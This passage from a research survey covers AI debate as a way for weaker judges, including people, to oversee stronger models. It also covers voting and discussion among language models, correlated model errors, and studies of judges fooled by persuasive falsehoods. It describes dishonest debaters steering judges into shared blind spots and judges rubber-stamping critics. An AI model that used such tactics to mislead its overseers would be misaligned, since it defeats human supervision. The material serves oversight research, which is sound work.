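The same rule defeats some true claims. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, a 10% doubt about each part could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true claim to have at least one stable argument:

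chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one part changes

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. It is 10 for the conclusion that needs all ten parts, but only 4 for a majority claim that two-thirds of the studies support, however many studies there are. A true claim loses if all the arguments for it are fragile, which they accept as erring on the side of safety. Their guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

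### How many judgments a debate needs

Two analyses from 2026 estimate the judge's workload in very different units. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (single yes-or-no entries) that a judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge reads the step's location, its output and its two inputs. For a computation with m steps, this takes log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The count is so small because the paper assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would affect the count.

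Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count whole human judgments and do not assume that Bob can find the error. In their example, a claim is true if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

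Whether a paper is sound may itself need an argument, so the splits can continue over several levels. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, one run of the debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it with 95% probability. With 99 parts at each level, judging every item at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no debate procedure can do fundamentally better if it can only use human judgment by asking for it. In their version, honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

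If the evidence is closely balanced, with exactly 50 of 99 papers supporting a claim, Alice therefore loses whether she says that most papers support it or that most do not. Her loss then shows only that the evidence is close, so it would be a mistake to take it as support for the opposite answer.

### Judges who share a mistake

Asking a judge about 91 many times doesn't help if the judge always gives the same wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

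Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable when each juror is independently unlikely to make a mistake, but less reliable when most jurors are likely to share the same mistake. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) likewise notes that systematic biases can reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

Debate is an especially hard test for a jury because the debaters choose which claim it sees. A jury that is right about 99.9% of claims can still get every debate wrong that a dishonest debater steers into the remaining 0.1%. For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues treat a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater can reach as crucial. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, larger panels made up of copies of one model did not correct the errors those copies shared.

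### When no checkable step decides

The work on prover-estimator debate and on sensitive arguments models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers small questions. The correct answer to the large question is then whatever follows from those small answers. This causes no problems for questions about prime numbers, where anyone can check the answers, but competent judges disagree on contested questions.

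Suppose two debaters agree that compulsory voting raises turnout and that enforcing it means fining people who stay at home, but disagree about whether the extra turnout is worth the fines. A judge who puts equal representation first will say yes, and one who puts personal freedom first will say no. Each verdict is correct by the theory's definition, and debaters trained to win would learn to open with the answer their judge prefers. So when no checkable step settles the question, the outcome reflects the judge's values. This is an inference from how the theory defines correctness, not a theorem.

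Sometimes the user wants to know the judge's preference. A person going on vacation is the authority on whether beaches matter more to them than mountains, but no single judge has that authority on a question about an election law.

A more hopeful view is that debate improves value disputes by removing errors. A passport that won't arrive in time can rule out a holiday in Bali, however much the judge likes beaches. If an opponent of compulsory voting says it does not affect turnout, the other debater can point to Australia, where turnout rose from under 60% in 1922 to over 91% in 1925 after voting became compulsory. An opponent who rejects all civic duties backed by fines but accepts compulsory jury service has to explain the difference or give up the principle.

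This view seems right, and it limits the inference to the disagreement that remains after the debaters have dealt with facts and inconsistencies. Judges with different values should agree more often after a good debate, to the extent that they had disagreed about facts. But the Australian figures do not show how much turnout is worth, and a false statement by one side is not evidence for the other side's values. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting a single argument of the opponent's. In a dispute about values, that rule could reward a debater for catching an error that has little to do with the main disagreement.

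People who think that moral questions have correct answers may hope for more. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments", and leave the question to experiments. Even if it can, the argument must start from premises the judge accepts, so it may bring out the judge's considered view instead of a first reaction.

Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be answered with confidence. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would then need to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks nothing about Alaska offsets. Under this rule, a report of both sides could win a debate on compulsory voting, but a judge who too easily accepted "nobody can know" about global warming would be rewarding false balance. They acknowledge that debate is useless if pleading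 ignorance always wins, and add that the opposite failure, when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, may go unnoticed.

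## Experiments on voting and group discussion among models

When questions have known answers, researchers can directly measure whether voting or discussion brings models closer to the truth. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested a form of voting called self-consistency. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model produces several lines of reasoning for the same question, and the most common final answer is chosen. If five samples on a word problem end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the method returns 18. It needs no extra training, and Wang and colleagues reported that it beat a single chain of thought "by a striking margin" on every task, with all four models they tried.

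A year later, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that multi-agent debate gave better results than single-model methods on six tasks of reasoning and factual accuracy. Those methods included having a model reflect on its own answer.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that once a model is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas when it reflects on that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They therefore made agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the debate and settled on a final answer. This worked well only if the opposition was moderate and the debate could stop early. Most such systems now end in a majority vote, a judge's decision or a consensus, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent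 Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025).

When a debate that ends in a vote outperforms a single answer, the improvement could come from the discussion, the vote, or both, and that comparison alone does not show which.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and discussion by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests, with two, three or five rounds of discussion. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B when every agent read all the others' answers.

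| Test (accuracy in %) | Single answer | Vote, no discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| School word problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| Continuing a short text | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
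| Which reply people preferred | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

They also tried arrangements where agents saw only some of the others, or where a central agent combined the answers each round. None of these averaged more than the 73.8% in the table for Qwen. For the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer averaged 62.0%, a vote 72.4% and the best debate 69.9%.

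Choi and colleagues conclude that most of the gain usually credited to debate comes from voting. For Llama, the best debate was on average 7.9 points more accurate than a single answer. Voting on the first answers alone gained 10.4 points, so the discussion that followed lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Some debates, including Qwen's after five rounds, were less accurate than a single answer.

Results differed by kind of question, which the averages don't show. Without the arithmetic test, Qwen's vote and its two-round debate would tie at 73%. In arithmetic, the agents make different mistakes, so the vote on their first answers is almost perfect, and discussion can only lead agents to abandon right answers. In medicine, logic and common sense, discussion did slightly better than the vote for Qwen, though its lead on the 126 logic questions was two questions. For Llama, the vote beat the same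 two-round debate on five of the seven tests.

Discussion can produce right answers that a vote on the first answers misses. Choi and colleagues showed this by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 77% for the vote. They also tried two rules that didn't use the key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary discussion, but neither beat the plain vote on average.

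A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result. On word problems, it scored 76% with a single answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with the best debate. Giving the small model's agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate more in medicine, where the best debate scored 84% and the vote 82%. On word problems, these agents did better by voting (94%) than by debating (89% at best).

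### Varied answers and stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested their two remedies, varied starting answers and trained confidence, on the same two small models. The training also taught agents to take account of the confidence others state. All the debates had five agents and five rounds. These are the average accuracies on six tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
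| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without discussion | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Compared with ordinary debate, varied answers added 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama, while trained confidence added 5.2 for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama. Together, the two remedies added only about 2 points over a simple vote.

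Even that comparison gives the new methods an advantage. Choosing varied answers takes ten samples, while the vote used five. The confidence method also requires training on questions with known answers, and training can help by itself. The last row of the table is a control for this, with agents trained to pick the best answer from a discussion but not rewarded for accurate confidence. Adding that reward raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

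Variety raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Final accuracy rose by far less, so the agents often failed to settle on the right answer even when one of them had started with it.

### How often models make the same mistake

A vote can correct models' errors only when those errors are spread across different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

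On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

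Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

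Better models' errors likely overlap more because these models no longer make careless slips, which vary from model to model. Their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer, or on questions where the answer key is wrong and good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. More accurate models still make fewer mistakes overall, but a second opinion from another good model corrects a smaller share of them.

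Liu examined the six graduate science questions, out of 198, on which the panel of four models was unanimously wrong according to the key. In two of them, the models were right but the grading program did not recognise their wording. One of the other four questions was how many revolutions a particle needs to reach a given energy in a synchrocyclotron, which accelerates particles by sending them in circles through an alternating voltage. All four models answered 2,500, but the correct answer is 3,536.

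The two numbers differ by a factor of √2. That fits a calculation in which the particle receives the full peak voltage at every crossing, when in fact it crosses at a moment when the voltage is only about 71% of its peak:

2,500 ÷ 0.707 ≈ 3,536

Here all four models made the same simplifying assumption and then calculated correctly, so they all voted for the same wrong answer. Had they made arithmetic slips instead, they would probably have produced four different numbers. A fifth model that made the same assumption would have added another vote for the wrong answer.

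### Juries, crowds and biased agreement

Three studies from 2026 reach very different verdicts on groups of models, mainly because the errors in their tasks differ.

Of these experiments, Liu's study of juries made up of different models has the most favourable results. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, a vote over 32 samples from one model got 13 right, while a vote over single answers from four different models got 21 right. Some of this gain could come from stronger models on the jury, so Liu also compared mixed juries with repeated samples at the same average accuracy. The mixed juries still led by 12 to 17 points on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest and on graduate science questions, they ranged from 1 point behind to 4 points ahead. Liu also notes that a vote does not beat the jury's best member when the members are very unequal.

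Forecasting is much harder for a crowd of models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events that people had bet play money on. The fairest test used 94 questions whose outcomes became known after all the models had finished training. The models' average forecast was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of those questions.

Douven also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. The models' average scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

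Weights learned from earlier questions improved the score to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were unlike the others', and had almost no relation to how accurate a model was by itself. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. But 0.241 is barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the weighted forecast beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

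Old questions can make a model's forecasts look better than they are, because the model may have read the outcome during training and remembered it. Many of the original 208 questions had this problem. On that full set, the average forecast of the five small models scored 36% worse than that of the ten larger commercial models, but it scored only 9% worse on the 94 questions without the problem.

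In the third study, *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), groups of agents chose stocks or compared pairs of chatbot answers over seven rounds of discussion. Okawa varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American stocks, or for answers written by the agents' own model, became a group consensus within one or two rounds. The groups that compared chatbot answers also agreed less with human ratings at low temperatures.

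To study this in isolation, Okawa used choices without a right answer, such as picking the letter O or I. If one option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the group's average choice changes roughly as follows:

new average = tanh[(conformity × number of agents seen × old average + initial lean) ÷ temperature]

The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and +1. Suppose each agent, left alone, would pick O 55% of the time. If conformity times the number of agents seen is half the temperature, the group settles at about 60% for O, rising to about 98% if that product is twice the temperature.

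In the model by Choi and colleagues, discussion does not change the average belief. In Okawa's model, by contrast, agents react more than proportionally to a small majority when the temperature is low, so a slight lean grows. This helps if the lean is towards the truth, but a lean towards a wrong answer grows in the same way.

Mixing models weakened the effect. On the scale from −1 to +1, groups that used only one model ended between −0.7 and +0.5, depending on the model and the bias Okawa added. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and +0.2. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the stock and rating tasks.

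### Rescuing a correct minority

When most agents are wrong but at least one is right, a vote always fails, and only a method that examines the reasoning can find the right answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose comparing the agents' reasoning at the point where it splits.

Suppose three agents are asked how many slices each of four friends gets if they split two large pizzas of 12 slices each and a small one of 8 equally. All three count 24 slices in the large pizzas. Two then add 12 for the small pizza and get 9 slices per friend. The third adds 8 and gets the correct answer, 8, but a majority vote selects 9.

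The method by Yang and colleagues breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing into a tree with a shared trunk ("24 slices") and two branches ("add 12" and "add 8"). At the fork, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the facts, the logic, the conditions of the problem and any assumptions. In this example, it only has to look up the size of the small pizza. If the chosen branch splits again, the auditor repeats the check.

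Yang and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. The majority's answer to a pizza problem was wrong. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counted a person, Kate, who did not belong in the total.

The auditor's input also includes the number of agents supporting each branch, which could bias it toward the more popular one. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on forks where the right branch was sometimes popular and sometimes not, so that popularity did not reliably indicate which branch was right.

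With groups of three agents, the method was about 3 points more accurate than a vote on average, across four ways of organising the agents and four tests. Its results on the two kinds of disagreement were as follows:

| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, only a minority right | Contest problems, majority right | Contest problems, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
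| Vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading all the reasoning | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| Auditor at the fork | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

The auditor sometimes overturns a correct majority, so its value depends on how common correct minorities are. On school problems, it gives the wrong answer in 2.7% of cases where the majority is right and the correct answer in 65% of cases where only a minority is right. It therefore raises accuracy if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On contest problems the break-even point is about one in ten, but the percentages behind that estimate may rest on very few questions (one of them, 81.82%, is what 9 out of 11 would give).

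An audit cannot help when every agent makes the same mistake. In the synchrocyclotron case, all four models used the same assumption, so there was no disagreement to inspect.

### What agreement among models is worth

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so several models that give the same answer may be repeating one textbook. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers who saw a car crash from opposite corners, since a mistake by one stranger gives little reason to expect the same mistake from the other. Discussion makes the models' answers even less independent, as it does when witnesses compare their stories before testifying, which is a reason to record each model's answer before the discussion starts.

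The measurements above give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and would agree on a third of those joint errors. An answer they agreed on would then be right 98% of the time:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3) ≈ 0.98

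With the error correlation of 0.47 that Liu found between models from different developers, both are right on 71.5% of questions and both wrong on 11.5%. If they agree on 60% of their joint errors, as in the Helm data, their shared answer is right 91% of the time:

0.715 ÷ (0.715 + 0.115 × 0.6) ≈ 0.91

Agreement is still more accurate than one model's 80%, but it leaves more than four times as many errors as agreement between independent witnesses would.

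A vote on a settled question therefore shows which answer the models tend to give. How strongly the vote supports that answer depends on how often such votes are right on similar questions with known answers. In Liu's experiments, unanimous panels were almost always right in mathematics but wrong on nearly a quarter of the science questions. If twenty models answer that human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, they are right, but the evidence for this is the measurements and the physics, and the twentieth model's answer adds almost nothing to it.

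Disagreement is also useful because it shows which answers need checking. Liu had two models answer each problem and consulted the full panel of four only when those two disagreed. On 500 mathematics problems, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four.

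## Experiments in which a model judges two opposed answers

Researchers test whether a model judge can pick the right answer from two opposed ones by staging debates on questions with known answers. They compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and after consultancy, in which it reads arguments for only one side. The judge is usually a weaker model than the debaters because it stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

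### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a reading test based on science-fiction stories several thousand words long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, for three rounds of up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

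With only the question and the two answers, the model judge was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. A consultant raised this to 54% and a debate to 76%. A judge that could read the whole story was right more than 92% of the time. (People who judged the same kind of debate did better still, with 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate.)

The 54% partly reflects how Khan and colleagues set up consultancy. Their consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50%. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in an earlier study of this kind accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A method can therefore beat consultancy without being very accurate.

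The rise from 48% to 76% is more informative, and most of it seems to come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that the judge did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and worse with the arguments alone. The debaters helped mainly by finding the relevant passages, while their arguments made the wrong answer easier to defend. More rounds of debate did not help, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, became less accurate after the second round.

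They also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a program can check quotations against a text.

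### Debates in which the judge sees everything

If debaters mainly help by passing on hidden facts, debate should help much less when the judge already has those facts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. For three datasets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. For the other six, which included school maths, logic, graduate science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

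Debate again beat consultancy across the tests. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden text | Debate with everything visible (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better than alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

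The advantage for GPT-3.5 in the last column was barely significant (p = 0.037). On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference. On questions with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read that text.

To see why judges went wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided incorrectly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in six of those the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked the reading that suited its answer.

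The logic puzzles show the main difficulty, which is that an argument helps only a judge that can follow it, and such a judge may not have needed the argument. A hidden passage, by contrast, helps any judge that can read it. Debate is therefore most useful to a judge that cannot find an error but can recognise one when a debater points it out. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training could widen the range of cases in which debate helps, since current models have had far more practice answering questions than judging debates.

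### Opposition by order and opposition by choice

In the experiments described so far, the debaters were assigned their stances. This guarantees that they disagree, even when an honest critic would have agreed with the other side. It also weakens consultancy, because half the consultants have to defend a false answer.

To estimate what would happen if the first speaker could choose its answer, Kenton and colleagues selected the cases in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. A judge that believed every such consultant would therefore be right 84% of the time instead of 50%, without being any better at judging.

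The judges believed these consultants about as readily when the consultants were wrong as when they were right. Adding an opponent, who had to defend the other answer, made the judges much better at noticing wrong choices but also made them reject more of the right ones. When 84% of first answers are right, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels more than five points gained on wrong ones. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with and without the opponent, and weaker judges did worse with the opponent.

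The fact that a critic objects to an answer is evidence against it only if the critic could have agreed. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and a critic that is free to agree or object rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If the critic objects, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 30% to 77%. If it agrees, the chance falls to 9%. If the rules make the critic object every time, the chance stays at 30% until the judge has examined the content of the objection.

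When a question is settled, assigning stances ensures that the judge still receives a polished essay for each side. A capable critic free to choose its stance would agree with an essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, so the judge would never receive a polished essay against it.

A weakness of free critics is that they share other models' mistakes. All four models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer to the synchrocyclotron question, and a critic that made the same assumption would have approved it. An opponent told to object would at least have had a reason to look for the flaw.

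### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested free critics in May 2026. A proposer writes its own answer, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model that sees the whole problem judges whether the proposer's answer is right. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic, so no model has to argue against its own answer.

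They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Working alone, the debaters solved between 60% and 74% of these problems, and the judges between 13% and 65%. They later added maths problems.

A judge that accepts every answer can look accurate if most answers are right, so the researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each F1 score combines two proportions. For wrong answers, these are the proportion of the judge's rejections that are correct and the proportion of wrong answers that it rejects. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 37.8%.

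The scores below come from the June 2026 version of the blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). "Answer only" means the judge saw the proposer's answer without speeches.

| Debaters / judge | Test | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
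| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

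On the original code and puzzle tests, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed.

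A commenter on the blog post worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly mixed. The authors replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. These gains are smaller than those in macro-F1 but still substantial.

In the maths results, the benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. The gpt-oss pair did 6 points better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when the judge saw only the answer. The proposer's one-sided speeches had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected this. Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the table's eight rows, but clearly beat showing the judge only the answer in just four.

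### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

Whether a pair gained depended on how well the critic checked answers compared with the judge. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge was already as good as the critic when it saw only the answer, so the critic could add little. The debaters in all five original pairs were better at checking answers than at solving problems, and correctly classified answers as right or wrong 76% to 91% of the time, but this wasn't enough to guarantee a gain.

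An earlier version of the post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of a judge that checked. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n points whose branch sizes add up to a given number s. A branch's size is the number of points in it, and the whole tree counts as one branch. The total is smallest, at 2n − 1, when all the other points hang directly from the root. The whole tree then has size n, and each of the other n − 1 points counts as a branch of size 1. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n.

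Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a case the program would get wrong, n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked out the minimum itself, followed the program through the example and rejected the program. It only had to check one claim about a tree with three points, rather than solve the problem.

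In another debate, the proposer's program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed for n = 0, as the critic correctly pointed out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that looked thorough, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special rule that was not in the program. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed debates in which the judge reached a correct verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, it did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and for the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges treated the critic's speech as testimony and summarised it.

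The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these figures suggest. They cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases where a judge checked a claim and still got it wrong. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were also within 3 points of the critic's, as would happen if they simply copied its verdict. The June version of the post concedes that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" much of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

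Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, and the three successful pairs were the most capable ones. With so few pairs, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability. A developer can still test the first condition before relying on a critic by measuring whether the critic beats the judge on some questions with known answers.

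### What the speeches add

Rebuttals added nothing measurable in these experiments. In the successful pairs on code and puzzles, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds, and Kenton and colleagues' judges did about as well after one round as after three.

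An earlier study was even less favourable to speeches. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy with older, smaller models. Debate was less accurate in 11, tied in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers, without any speeches, were at least as accurate in nearly every condition. One of the judges, Qwen3-4B, also gained nothing from debate in the later study.

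In half of these comparisons, two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. The judge made its most serious errors when both solutions were wrong. On programming problems, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 11% of these cases after a debate and 62% after hearing two consultants who did not respond to each other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident speakers answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

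They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. In the two-proposer format, seeing the debate instead of only the answers changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. If the explanation is right, the harm resembles false balance, because in both cases people draw a conclusion from the format that the evidence doesn't support. A reader who sees two opposed experts may assume that the truth lies between them, and a judge who sees two debaters may assume that one of them is right.

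A commenter objected that a critic who is allowed to agree is not a debater, and that the later experiments by Elasky and colleagues show only that a judge does better with a good assistant. That seems a fair description of the results. They don't show whether debaters with opposed incentives would do better, but for someone who just wants correct answers, an assistant that objects only when it sees a problem may be more useful than an opponent who always objects.

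### Persuasive falsehoods and partial checks

When copies of one model debate each other, the copy defending the right answer is usually more persuasive, as both Khan et al. and Kenton et al. found. This advantage may disappear if the two sides argue in different ways.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). One copy of a model explained the true answer in neutral terms. Another had to defend a false answer with confidence and emotion, without admitting any doubt. A third copy read both answers, without any rebuttals, then chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

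They tested five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each model sometimes chose the persuasive falsehood, often with high confidence. To capture this, Agarwal and Khanna weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

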